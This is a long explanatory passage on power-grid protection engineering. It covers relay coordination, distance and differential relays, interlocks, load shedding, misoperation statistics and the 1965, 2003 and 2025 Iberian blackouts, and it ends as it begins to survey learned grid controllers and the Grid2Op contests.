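Suppose one relay protects a line and another, closer to the power station, backs it up. The first relay has a pickup of 400 A and the backup 800 A. A fault on the line draws 2,000 A through both, which is five times the first relay's pickup and 2.5 times the backup's.

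The near relay has a TMS of 0.1 and trips in 0.43 seconds. The backup has to allow extra time for the near breaker to open and for errors in both relays' timing. *Towards Plug-and-Play Protection for Meshed Distribution Systems with DG* (2018) uses 0.3 seconds, which it describes as protection engineers' most frequent choice. The backup should therefore trip after 0.73 seconds, and rearranging the formula gives its setting:

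TMS = 0.73 × (2.5^0.02 − 1) / 0.14 ≈ 0.096

The backup has the lower time setting and is still slower, because the same fault is a smaller multiple of its pickup current. The margin between the two relays depends on the size of the fault:

| Fault current | Near relay | Backup relay | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 A | 0.63 s | 1.65 s | 1.02 s |
| 2,000 A | 0.43 s | 0.73 s | 0.30 s |
| 4,000 A | 0.30 s | 0.41 s | 0.11 s |

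These settings work if the line's fault current can't exceed 2,000 A. If a developer later connects generators that raise that maximum to 4,000 A, the backup may trip before the near breaker has finished opening, and customers on healthy lines lose power. *Mitigating the Impact of Distributed Generations on Relay Coordination* (2021) warns that small generators on distribution lines can invalidate existing settings in this way. It gives 0.3 to 0.6 seconds as the acceptable margin.

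Raising the backup's TMS to 0.14 restores the margin at 4,000 A. It also lengthens the backup's delay at 2,000 A from 0.73 to 1.06 seconds, so a fault that the near breaker fails to clear does more damage. Engineers have to repeat this exercise along every chain of relays. A North American standard, NERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*, is meant to keep relays operating in the intended sequence.

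### Distance and differential relays

On a network with many paths, current alone does not reliably show where a fault is. A distance relay divides voltage by current to get an impedance, which grows with the length of line between the relay and the fault. If a line has an impedance of 20 ohms and the relay measures 12 ohms, the fault is about 60 per cent of the way along. Most distance relays also use the timing of the current relative to the voltage to tell whether the fault is ahead or behind.

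Engineers divide the relay's reach into zones. Lecture slides from Michigan Tech (2016) give typical figures, which are applied here to the 20-ohm line:

| Zone | Typical reach | Example setting | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80–90% of the line | 17 ohms | None |
| 2 | 120–150% | 25 ohms | Short |
| 3 | 200% or more | 40 ohms | Longer |

Zone 1 stops short of the far end because a small measurement error could otherwise make a fault on the next line look like one on this line. Zone 2 covers the rest of the line and backs up the equipment at the far substation. *Application of Settings*, a chapter of a relay manual, gives Zone 2's usual delay as 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, long enough for the next line's own relay and breaker to act first. Zone 3 reaches further, in case protection on a neighbouring line fails.

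A differential relay compares the current entering equipment with the current leaving it. If 1,000 A enters a transformer winding and an equivalent current leaves, the transformer is healthy, even if a fault elsewhere has raised both currents well above normal. If 6,000 A enters and nothing leaves, the fault is inside the transformer. The relay maker SEL rates differential relays as the most selective of these types because engineers can match their boundaries exactly to the protected equipment. However, a differential relay provides no backup for neighbouring equipment, and on a long line it needs a communication channel between the two ends.

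### Heavy load that resembles a fault

A distance relay can respond to heavy load as if it were a distant fault, because high current and low voltage both reduce the impedance it measures. Consider a 345-kilovolt line rated at 2,000 A. At full load and normal voltage, the relay measures about 100 ohms. If a neighbouring line fails, the current might rise to 2,500 A while the voltage drops to 85 per cent of normal, and the relay then measures 68 ohms. A zone 3 setting that reaches 70 ohms at that angle would disconnect a healthy line while the grid is already strained by the loss of its neighbour.

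The loadability rules that FERC approved in 2010 address this danger. One criterion forbids the relay from operating at or below 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating, taking the rating for a duration as close as possible to four hours. Engineers have to check a distance relay at 85 per cent of normal voltage, with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees. NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings* (2024) gives the resulting limit on its reach at that angle:

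maximum reach = 0.85 × voltage / (√3 × 1.5 × rated current)

For the line in the example, this is 56 ohms, so the 70-ohm setting breaks the rule.

NERC explains the factor of 1.5 as an approximation of what a line can carry for 15 minutes, plus a margin for inaccurate equipment. Owners who have calculated a line's actual 15-minute rating may use 115 per cent of that rating instead. Transformers have a similar rule, since most can carry 50 per cent more than their rated load for several minutes without damage.

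If following the rule shortens a relay's reach and leaves some distant faults without backup protection, engineers have to cover those faults another way, for example with a second relay at the neighbouring substation.

### Tripping when needed and only when needed

In protection engineering, dependability is a relay's tendency to trip when it should, and relay security is its tendency not to trip when it should not. A more sensitive setting usually improves dependability but reduces relay security.

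Adding relays does not remove the conflict by itself. Suppose a relay misses 1 per cent of the faults it should clear and trips wrongly in 1 per cent of the disturbances it should ignore. If the errors of different relays are independent, the results depend on how engineers combine them:

| Arrangement | Missed faults | Wrong trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two can trip | 0.01% | 2% |
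| Both of two must agree | 2% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two-out-of-three voting improves both figures. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a book on industrial safety systems, explains that it also keeps working after one relay fails. A trip then needs only one of the other two relays if the failed one is stuck in the tripping position, and both if it is stuck in the non-tripping position.

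The same conflict arises when the relays at the two ends of a line communicate, because engineers have to decide in advance what a relay should do when it receives no signal. In a permissive scheme, a relay trips quickly for a fault beyond zone 1 only if it receives a signal from the other end, whereas in a blocking scheme it trips unless it receives one. If the channel fails, the permissive scheme may be slow to clear a real fault, and the blocking scheme may disconnect a healthy line because of a fault elsewhere.

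In *Line Protection*, Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues (2010) estimated the reliability of several protection arrangements by identifying which combinations of component failures would make each one fail. They counted a fault as missed if the protection did not clear it within six cycles, a tenth of a second. The table converts their rates of unwanted trips into the average time between trips.

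| Arrangement | Missed per million faults | One unwanted trip every |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permissive scheme | 2,562 | 43 years |
| Basic blocking scheme | 2,122 | 21 years |
| Duplicate permissive schemes | 168 | 37 years |
| Two-out-of-three voting, fully separate | 160 | 1,092 years |
| Voting, with two schemes sharing a battery, a channel and sensing transformers | 1,464 | 98 years |

The blocking scheme used a less reliable kind of channel than the permissive scheme, so the difference between their results does not come from the schemes alone. The effect of shared equipment is clearer. When two of the three voting relays depend on the same battery, channel and sensing transformers, one failure can remove two votes, and the arrangement misses about nine times as many faults as it would without this sharing.

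Schweitzer and colleagues put the cost of the relays, engineering and wiring at $21,140 for the basic scheme, $36,770 for a duplicate one and $50,110 for voting. These figures assume the substation already has enough batteries, channels and transformers. Fully separating this equipment could cost much more, so owners are tempted to share it.

Mistakes common to all the relays are another weakness, because three relays with the same wrong setting can all vote for the wrong action. When the model included these shared errors, missed faults rose from 168 to 1,178 per million for duplicate schemes and from 160 to 1,170 for fully separate voting. Nearly all of the increase came from mistakes in settings or design, and very little from hardware or firmware. Thorough commissioning tests and settings reviews brought both figures below 270.

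Engineers disagree about whether using relays from different manufacturers would help. Guidelines in Texas generally advise against using two identical systems, because a design flaw could disable both. Schweitzer and colleagues reply that different manufacturers often buy the same components. In their model, relays from one manufacturer do slightly better, because they assume that engineers make more setting errors when they have to learn two products. That assumption is plausible, but they based it on judgement rather than measurement, and they work for a relay manufacturer. Their argument is more convincing on settings than on hardware, since buying a second brand does not correct a wrong value for the line's impedance.

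Of the 168 missed faults per million in the duplicate arrangement, 160 come from breakers that receive a trip signal but fail to interrupt the current, which adding relays cannot fix. Breaker-failure protection starts a timer when a relay sends a trip signal, and if current is still flowing when the time runs out, it trips all the surrounding breakers. This takes longer and disconnects more equipment than a normal trip. Where nearby generators would fall out of step before the backup could finish, the owner may need to install a second breaker in series with the first.

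The right balance also depends on location. Near a large power station, a missed fault could destabilise generators within a fraction of a second. On a heavily loaded network with few spare paths, an unwanted trip may be the greater danger. So a utility can reasonably choose different arrangements for two lines of the same voltage.

### Devices that refuse a command

The relays described so far disconnect equipment after something has gone wrong. Interlocks and synchronism-check relays are closer to a veto, because they can block a switching command before it takes effect.

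Substations contain disconnect switches, which open a visible gap so workers can see that equipment is isolated. These switches cannot interrupt a large current, so opening one under load can create an arc that injures people and destroys equipment. An interlock prevents this by allowing the switch to move only when the breaker in series with it is open. In an electrical interlock, the switch motor's control circuit runs through a contact on the breaker. This contact is open while the breaker is closed, so the motor receives no power, whoever gave the command.

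A synchronism-check relay guards against closing a breaker between two live parts of a grid whose voltages are out of step. The voltage across the open breaker depends on the angle between them. If both sides have normal voltage, it is

2 × sin(angle / 2) × normal voltage

When both sides of an open breaker are at normal voltage, the voltage across it depends on the phase angle between them. It is 17 per cent of normal at 10 degrees, 100 per cent at 60 degrees and 200 per cent at 180 degrees. Closing the breaker at a large angle causes a surge of current and a sudden twisting force on nearby generators.

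The limits are tightest for connecting a generator. SEL cites standards that require an angle within 10 degrees, a voltage difference of 0 to +5 per cent and a frequency difference of no more than 0.067 hertz. At that frequency difference, the angle changes by 24 degrees per second, so if a breaker takes a tenth of a second to close, the angle will have moved 2.4 degrees from the one measured when the command arrived. The frequency limit matters because the grid forces the generator's heavy rotor to match the grid's speed almost at once, as SEL explains elsewhere.

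Engineers can allow larger angles for connections between parts of a grid. One GE Vernova relay can be set from 10 to 60 degrees. A low setting protects equipment better, but it could prevent operators from reconnecting a line when heavy flows elsewhere have increased the angle.

Engineers can build a cautious default into the hardware, as an older GE relay shows. Its contacts stay open unless there is voltage on both sides of the breaker and the angle is within the setting. If neither side has voltage, a spring holds the contacts open. On its own, this default would also stop operators from re-energising a dead line after a blackout, so some models include voltage detectors that bypass the check when one or both sides are dead. This bypass creates a new way to fail, because a blown fuse in the voltage circuit could make a live line appear dead.

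Some substations combine both kinds of check. In a centralised arrangement described by SEL, one module reads the positions of all breakers and disconnect switches and gives permission to close, while another compares the voltages on either side of the chosen breaker. Wrong position data from one switch can lead the first module to block a safe command or allow a dangerous one.

These vetoes are simple partly because blocking a breaker from closing usually leaves the grid in a tolerable state. The breaker can normally stay open for a few more minutes while operators adjust the voltages. Blocking a breaker from opening during a fault would be far more dangerous, so engineers leave the synchronism check out of the trip circuit.

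### Fixed responses for the whole grid

A relay that protects a single line cannot handle widespread dangers such as a large loss of generation. For these, grids rely on under-frequency load shedding, which disconnects customers in steps. Each load-shedding relay can measure the frequency at its own substation, so it needs no message from a control centre.

Suppose a 60-hertz grid loses 20 per cent of its generation, and its spinning machines store enough energy to supply their rated power for 4 seconds. Relays disconnect 10 per cent of demand at each of three levels, 59.3, 58.9 and 58.5 hertz, and each disconnection takes a quarter of a second. If the remaining generators do not change their output, frequency at first falls by 1.5 hertz per second. The first block of customers loses power after about 0.7 seconds and the second after 1.0 second. Supply and demand then match, and frequency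 stops falling at about 58.7 hertz.

With half the stored energy, frequency falls twice as fast and passes 58.5 hertz before the second block has disconnected, so the third set of relays operates too. The grid sheds 30 per cent of its demand to make up for losing 20 per cent of its generation, and frequency starts to rise. Every relay has followed its settings, but those settings suited a grid with more spinning machines.

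The size of each block can also change. If a very large data centre connects to a feeder that a relay is set to disconnect, the relay may shed far more demand than planners intended. Ndusorouwa reports that NERC's working group is studying how large new loads affect protection, including load-shedding schemes that adapt to conditions.

A remedial action scheme is a fixed response to a specific event that planners have studied in advance. When it detects a combination of conditions, such as the loss of a particular line while the flow exceeds a set level, it takes a prepared action, such as disconnecting a generator.

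Operators want such schemes because they allow a station to send more power over the same lines. In the earlier example, a power station supplies a city over two lines that can each carry 700 MW, so N-1 security limits the station to 700 MW in total. Suppose the owner installs a scheme that disconnects a 300 MW generating unit if either line fails while the station is producing more than 700 MW. The station can then send 900 MW, because if one line fails, the scheme cuts output to 600 MW, which the other line can carry. Generators elsewhere must have enough reserve to replace the lost 300 MW.

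The scheme lowers the cost of dispatch, but the grid now relies on it whenever the station produces more than 700 MW. Line B is overloaded if the scheme fails to act when line A goes out, and the grid needlessly loses 300 MW of generation if the scheme acts by mistake. A protective device that lets operators run closer to the limit therefore must be more dependable than one that only adds margin to a grid that is already N-1 secure.

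N-1 calculations should also account for automatic actions. WECC found that its regional planning models had not explicitly represented the overcurrent relays that tripped in the 2011 blackout, and it set up a task force to add relays and remedial action schemes. Under the task force's specification for overcurrent relays, the software finds the lines whose current exceeds pickup after a loss, trips those whose relays would operate first, and recalculates the flows. It repeats this until no more relays would trip, so planners can see whether losing one line would lead to the loss of others.

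## How often the checks and relays fail, and what follows

North American utilities must review how their protection systems performed and report every misoperation, meaning a failure to trip, a late trip or an unnecessary trip. These reports show how often relays misoperate in everyday service. Most misoperations disconnect only one line or generator, so blackout inquiries better show how severe the consequences can be.

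### Misoperations in North America

Protection systems across the continent operated 19,370 times in 2024, and utilities reported 1,085 misoperations, or about three a day, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). That is a rate of 5.6 per cent. In 2020 there were 1,170 misoperations and 18,296 operations, a rate of 6.4 per cent. The regions differ widely:

| Region | Rate in 2020 | Rate in 2024 |
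|---|---|---|
| Midwest and central Canada (MRO) | 8.4% | 6.1% |
| Northeast and eastern Canada (NPCC) | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (RF) | 10.9% | 7.3% |
| Southeast (SERC) | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| Texas (Texas RE) | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| West (WECC) | 4.7% | 4.5% |

More recent regional figures are similar. WECC recorded 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 per cent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projected a 2025 rate for the Midwest close to the previous year's 6 per cent.

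Incorrect settings caused 26 per cent of the 2024 misoperations. Another 9 per cent happened because workers left equipment in the wrong condition after a job, and design errors and logic errors caused 4 per cent each. Human error therefore accounts for 43 per cent. This broadly matches the model by Schweitzer and colleagues, in which mistakes in settings and design mattered far more than hardware faults once engineers had duplicated the relays.

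NERC also sorts misoperations by whether the equipment tripped unnecessarily, tripped late or did not trip at all. Unnecessary trips have long made up the great majority. If late and missing trips were a tenth of the 2024 total, there would have been about 110 of them and nearly 1,000 unnecessary trips. This kind of imbalance would be expected when engineers install two relays and let either one trip the breaker, because that arrangement misses fewer faults but trips unnecessarily more often.

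### Reading the misoperation rate

NERC calculates the 5.6 per cent rate by dividing misoperations by operations. Neither number is a count of faults, so the rate does not mean that relays mishandle one fault in 18. Some misoperations happen when there is no fault, and the count of operations leaves out every occasion on which a relay correctly did nothing.

Suppose a region has 100 faults in a year and its relays clear all of them. Relays on healthy lines also trip wrongly four times during those faults, and relays trip another four times when there is no fault. That makes eight misoperations in 108 operations, a rate of 7.4 per cent, although every fault was cleared. If each fault also raised the current in 20 relays that should not have tripped, there were 2,000 opportunities for a wrong trip during a fault and four wrong trips, a rate of 0.2 per cent.

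Now suppose better weather halves the number of faults and the wrong trips that go with them. The four calm-day trips still happen, so there are six misoperations in 56 operations. The rate rises to 10.7 per cent even though the relays are no worse.

Something like this happened in the Northeast, where about half of all misoperations occur without a fault. NERC attributes the region's higher rate partly to fewer operations, probably because of milder conditions, better tree trimming or new equipment. But misoperations also rose, from 145 in 2023 to 191 in 2024. NERC cites flooding, repeated misoperations on equipment awaiting repair, more misoperations by generator owners and one company's change in reporting criteria.

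Misoperations are much more prominent in serious events. Of the 60 transmission-related events in 2024 that met NERC's criteria for analysis, 34 involved a misoperation, compared with 46 of 70 in 2023. A large disturbance tests more relays than an ordinary fault does, so these figures do not show that misoperations caused more than half of the events. However, ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) warns that a misoperation can make an event significantly more severe.

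### Failures of the control-room software

The state estimator and contingency analysis run on an energy management system, the main software in a control room. NERC calculates that these systems were available 99.992 per cent of the time from 2020 to 2024, which is about 42 minutes of downtime a year for each system.

Even so, utilities reported 42 events in 2024 in which they lost some or all of the software's functions. In 27 of them, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control the grid through it. The causes included an expired licence for the software that linked two control centres, and a wrong time setting after a failed GPS clock was replaced. None of the events led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer demand.

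Another ten events involved the loss of state estimation or contingency analysis, up from six in 2023. The main cause was errors in models of neighbouring grids. Many operators have extended their models to predict the effects of outages beyond their own borders. This lets them check more contingencies, but it also makes the software depend on more outside data. If a neighbour opens a new substation without telling them, their model can end up with the wrong network map.

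The availability figure also leaves out the time the software spends running normally on wrong data, such as an incorrect breaker position. An hour's software outage may do no harm on a quiet night but can hide an approaching blackout on a heavily loaded afternoon.

### The 1965 Northeast blackout

At 5:16 p.m. on 9 November 1965, a backup relay disconnected one of five 230-kilovolt lines that carried power from the Sir Adam Beck hydroelectric station, near Niagara Falls, towards Toronto. Although the line had no fault, its flow had exceeded the relay's setting of 375 MW, which was below what the line could safely carry. Demand had grown since engineers chose the setting, which the operators did not know. The other four lines tripped within about two and a half seconds.

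The other lines tripped because losing the first pushed their loads above their relay settings. If five lines each carry 370 MW and one trips, the remaining four have to carry about 460 MW each. With relays set at 375 MW on every line, the corridor could survive the loss of one line only if each carried no more than 300 MW beforehand. An N-1 calculation that used the lines' thermal limits and ignored the relay settings would have allowed a much higher flow.

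The power that had been going to Toronto surged into New York State. Generators fell out of step, more relays operated, and the grid broke into pieces whose generation did not match their demand. About 30 million people lost power, some for 13 hours.

The first relay prevented no damage, since the line was healthy. Some later trips did protect equipment from violent swings in power. The blackout itself damaged the bearings of a large turbine in New York City, because the electric pumps that supplied them with oil lost power while the turbine was still slowing down.

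Utilities responded by founding NERC and coordinating their planning more closely. They also made much wider use of under-frequency load shedding, which disconnects some customers in an isolated part of the grid to keep the rest from losing power.

### The 2003 Northeast blackout

The blackout of 14 August 2003 began with failures in control rooms. A joint US-Canadian task force found that the regional coordinator, MISO, had no reliable state estimation for most of the afternoon. At about 12:15 p.m., its state estimator produced a poor result because the software still listed an out-of-service line in Indiana as connected. An analyst corrected the error but forgot to turn the estimator's automatic runs back on. When staff noticed at about 2:40 p.m., the estimator failed again because its data did not include the outage of a line in Ohio. It was not fully working until 4:04 p.m.

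The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working at 2:14 p.m. Its operators received no warning of the failure, so the absence of alarms suggested that nothing was wrong. Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into overgrown trees, and relays disconnected them. All three were carrying less than their rated load, and the first was at only 44 per cent of it.

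Each line loss shifted more power onto the remaining lines and lowered the voltage. With a working contingency analysis, operators might have seen after the first loss that the grid could not withstand another. They would still have had time to reduce the flows, if necessary by disconnecting customers around Cleveland.

Just before 4:06 p.m., a distance relay tripped another 345-kilovolt line, from Sammis to Star, although the line had no fault. The relay had a long backup reach and responded to the very high current and low voltage as if they came from a distant fault. Relays with similarly long reaches tripped more than a dozen other lines, and the cascade spread through Michigan, Ontario and New York within about seven minutes. About 50 million people lost power, and it was not restored in parts of the United States for four days.

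Relays correctly tripped the lines that touched trees, because each had a real short circuit. The Sammis-Star trip removed an overloaded but healthy line at a critical time, although the line would probably have sagged or overheated eventually if nobody had reduced the flow. Later, relays separated part of western New York from the rest of the grid. That area had enough hydroelectric power to keep running, and operators used it to help restore the rest. Most of the disconnected equipment was undamaged.

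Compliance with NERC's standards had been largely voluntary, but in 2005 the US Congress passed a law that made them enforceable, with penalties for breaches. New standards covered tree clearance and operators' tools. The relay loadability rules that FERC approved in 2010 addressed distance relays that trip on heavy load.

### Hidden failures

A hidden failure is a defect that has no effect until another event puts the equipment under stress. The power engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why relays so often made large disturbances worse. Suppose the part of a distance relay that detects a fault's direction has broken. On an ordinary day, the relay measures a high impedance and does nothing, as a working relay would. When a short circuit occurs on the line behind it, the relay responds as if the fault were ahead and disconnects a healthy line.

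Defects can accumulate because nobody notices them between tests. If a defect appears at a steady rate and engineers find it only at the next test, the average share of defective relays is roughly

defects per relay per year × years between tests / 2

If each relay develops a defect once every 100 years on average and is tested every six years, about 3 per cent of relays are defective at any time. When a fault stresses ten relays, there is then a 26 per cent chance that at least one of them is defective. Not every defect would cause a wrong trip, but a low failure rate per relay can still add up to a substantial risk for the area around a fault.

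Hidden failures also weaken N-1 security because they can disconnect another element within a fraction of a second, before operators can recover from the first loss. The second loss is likely to be close to the first, where the grid most needs an alternative path.

A wrong or outdated setting can similarly go unnoticed. The relay near Niagara worked correctly as long as the flow stayed below 375 MW, and long-reaching distance relays caused little trouble until current was very high and voltage was low. Years without a wrong trip at moderate load are therefore weak evidence that a relay will work correctly in an emergency.

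### The Iberian blackout of 2025

In Spain and Portugal, many of the outdated or unsuitable settings were on generators. On 28 April 2025, both countries' mainland grids collapsed within about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, which was all the demand connected to each grid. Digital Substation, a trade publication, also reports that the grid was N-1 secure that morning in all the operators' coordinated calculations.

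The problem was high voltage. A long high-voltage line supplies reactive power when it is lightly loaded and consumes it when it is heavily loaded, so voltage tends to rise as flows fall. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing the extra reactive power, and operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb it.

Spanish rules at the time required most wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW it produces. If its output falls from 500 to 250 MW, it absorbs 50 units instead of 100, and the 50 units it no longer absorbs raise the grid's voltage. A plant that trips stops absorbing reactive power entirely.

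The sequence below comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), which is a briefing on the official inquiry, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the inquiry's 472-page report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two episodes; operators calm them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises voltage |
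| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
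| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

Spain's grid had almost no margin between the voltages allowed in normal operation and those at which generators could disconnect. Spain let voltage on its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts at times, while most of Europe uses an upper limit of 420. Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so some could follow the rules and still trip at a voltage that operators were allowed to reach.

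Some generators did not meet the overvoltage requirements. The inquiry found overvoltage relays set below the required thresholds, and others that tripped instantly when they should have waited for a brief rise to pass. Digital Substation reports at least ten trips that broke the requirements. Some relays also measured voltage inside the plant's own network instead of at its connection to the grid, where the voltage can differ. According to Power Magazine, another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units either cut their output quickly or disconnected for unknown reasons.

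Operators had little chance to intervene. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Staff had disconnected some of the other reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations briefly lowered the voltage, and reconnecting them required a manual decision. The blog gruizlegal (2026) reprints the inquiry's finding that voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its reference value for only 16 seconds. Under Europe's scale for classifying incidents, a voltage violation must last more than 30 seconds to count.

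Load shedding worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. It was meant to correct low frequency, but disconnecting customers also reduces the flow on lines, which tends to raise voltage. In the inquiry's simulations, extra inertia from more spinning machines did not by itself keep Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, but a larger reserve of equipment able to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

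The relays on the French border probably limited the damage. They separated the French and Spanish grids after the two had fallen out of step, and ENTSO-E reports no disturbance in the rest of Europe except in a small area of southern France. Operators had restored Portugal's transmission grid by 12:22 a.m. the next day and Spain's by about 4 a.m., roughly 12 and 16 hours after the collapse.

The inquiry recommended that generators respond directly to voltage, that shunt reactors switch automatically, and that Spain adopt the 420-kilovolt limit. It also asked grid operators to verify generators' protection settings and to investigate unexpected trips on ordinary days, before the same defect can contribute to a blackout. These recommendations are voluntary. Many of the causes resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, and the panel amended two recommendations from the inquiry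 into that incident to cover rapid rises in voltage.

### Data centres that disconnect themselves

Customers also have protective equipment, and grid operators may not know its settings. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States and caused a permanent short circuit. Relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. The line then reconnected automatically several times, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage. Voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, and the relays cleared the fault correctly each time.

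About 1,500 MW of data-centre demand nevertheless disappeared from the grid. NERC's *Incident Review* traced most of the loss to a counting rule in the data centres' own controls. A data centre can ride through one voltage dip on batteries and return to the grid almost at once. But after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, the rule switches it to backup generators until somebody reconnects it by hand. The first three dips came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW disconnected together and stayed off for hours.

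The rule makes sense for a single data centre, since repeated dips may mean worse is coming and the batteries can't last long. Reconnecting the line automatically also makes sense, because most short circuits on overhead lines are temporary. The loss was large because the two acted together and many data centres in the area used similar controls. This time, frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back down by disconnecting equipment that had been supporting it.

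A larger event followed in Virginia on 22 July 2026. Relays correctly removed a faulty 230-kilovolt line, and 2,970 MW of data centres switched to backup power. According to PJM, this raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW of data centres to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW. Its operators reduced generation and restored the balance within nine minutes.

In the second wave, as in the Iberian blackout, disconnections raised the voltage and the higher voltage caused more disconnections, but this time customers disconnected instead of generators. The Virginia event stopped by itself. The American Public Power Association reports that NERC counted two data-centre losses of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW, so grid operators can no longer treat these events as anomalies.

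### How correct trips add up

Most of the devices in these events operated as set. More reliable hardware would not have changed how the relay near Niagara or the data centres' counting rule worked. Each device protected one piece of equipment using local measurements, and had no information about how many others were about to act.

Whether a trip leads to a cascade depends on how far it pushes other devices towards their limits. Suppose voltage on part of a grid is 434 kilovolts, and every solar plant that trips raises it by 1 kilovolt. The plants trip at 435, 437, 439 kilovolts and so on. If a disturbance raises the voltage to 435, the first plant trips and the voltage reaches 436, which is too low to trip the second, so the disturbance ends.

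If the thresholds are instead 435, 436, 437 and so on, the same small disturbance disconnects every plant. The first trip raises the voltage to 436, which trips the second plant, and its loss trips the third. None of the relays has malfunctioned, so an engineer who inspected any one of them would find nothing wrong.

Time delays can stop one trip from causing others. If each plant waits two seconds before tripping and automatic equipment can bring the voltage down within one second, no plant trips in either case. This is why the instantaneous trips in Spain mattered, and why switching shunt reactors manually was such a weakness.

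A simple model describes the same effect for outages in general. If each trip causes an average of r further trips, and r is less than 1, one initial trip leads to an average total of

1 / (1 − r)

If each trip causes r further trips on average, the expected total, including the first, is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. When r reaches 1, the expected total is limited only by how much equipment the grid has left to disconnect. Because r rises as lines become more heavily loaded or voltage moves closer to a shared trip threshold, a grid can lose elements harmlessly for years and then collapse after a similar loss when r is higher. Real cascades are less regular because each trip changes the conditions for the next.

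Planners can easily miss the danger if their N-1 calculations assume that every generator and customer stays connected at the new voltages. Their models need to include the actual settings of the devices that disconnect generators and customers, as well as those of the relays on lines.

### The damage that trips prevent

Removing the relays would be much worse. North American protection systems operated correctly more than 18,000 times in 2024. Many of those operations cleared short circuits that could otherwise have burned through conductors, started fires or destroyed transformers. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace. Spain's grid was running again in less than a day largely because its lines, transformers and power stations still worked.

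It is more useful to compare tripping now with tripping slightly later or at a slightly higher threshold. A short circuit requires immediate action, because every extra cycle of fault current adds to the damage and may push generators out of step. But equipment can often tolerate a moderate rise in voltage for a few seconds, so an owner who sets a relay to trip instantly on such a rise gains little extra protection, while the grid loses a generator it may badly need.

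The owner, however, doesn't bear most of the cost of a blackout. Suppose that 50 plants would each face $10,000 a year in extra expected damage if they delayed their overvoltage trips, and that delaying them all would reduce the annual chance of a $1 billion blackout by one in a thousand. The delays would cost $500,000 a year and save an average of $1 million a year. But an owner who delays the trips at one plant pays the full $10,000, receives only a small part of the benefit, and can't prevent the blackout if the other 49 plants keep their old settings.

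This gives regulators a reason to require equipment to stay connected through brief disturbances, which engineers call ride-through. PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar plants in 2019, after many had disconnected during minor faults. Data centres don't yet have mandatory ride-through requirements. In July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. PJM doesn't expect the ride-through requirements until 2027.

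## What learned controllers do on power grids today

The devices in these blackouts followed settings that engineers had chosen in advance. Learned controllers instead get their decision rules from training. Researchers have built them for several jobs on the grid, mostly in simulation. Most of the control-room tools that operators describe as AI only make recommendations, and one of the best documented has no trained decision rule.

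### Four tasks

The most studied task is switching. A large substation often has two busbars joined by a breaker called a coupler. While the coupler is closed, the two busbars act as a single connection point. If operators open it and divide the lines between the busbars, power that passed straight through has to take another route, which can relieve an overloaded line elsewhere. Switching costs very little because no generator has to change its output. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple switching plans could reduce congestion by 10 to 20 per cent. Grid operators still rarely use them because the right configuration for each situation is hard to find.

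A second task is redispatch, which means moving generators away from their scheduled output to relieve a line. It is often expensive, as the three-bus example showed. A third is choosing the voltages that generators should hold.

The fourth is approximating the dispatch optimisation. Engineers solve many examples with conventional software and train a neural network to reproduce the answers, so that it can propose a new dispatch almost instantly. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory report for the US Department of Energy, describes versions in which a physics-based calculation then verifies the proposal. This check matters because earlier learned models produced a low share of secure dispatches on a 300-bus network.

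Switching gives the clearest reason to use learning. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) counts the possible configurations of a simulated grid used in a 2022 contest. The grid has 186 lines with two ends each, 62 generators, 91 loads and 7 storage units, which makes 532 connections. Each can go to either of two busbars, so there are up to 2^532 configurations, or about 10^160, which is too many for any computer to test. A neural network does most of its computing during training, so it can then suggest an action in a fraction of a second.

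NESO lists finding new strategies as a strength of machine learning, but warns that trained models are fragile when the network changes. Grids change whenever a line goes out for maintenance, so this weakness would affect ordinary operation as well as emergencies.

### Grid2Op and its contests

Much of the research on switching uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator. RTE, the French transmission operator, has used it for the Learning to Run a Power Network contests. The contestants' programs, known as agents, control a simulated grid in steps that usually represent five minutes.

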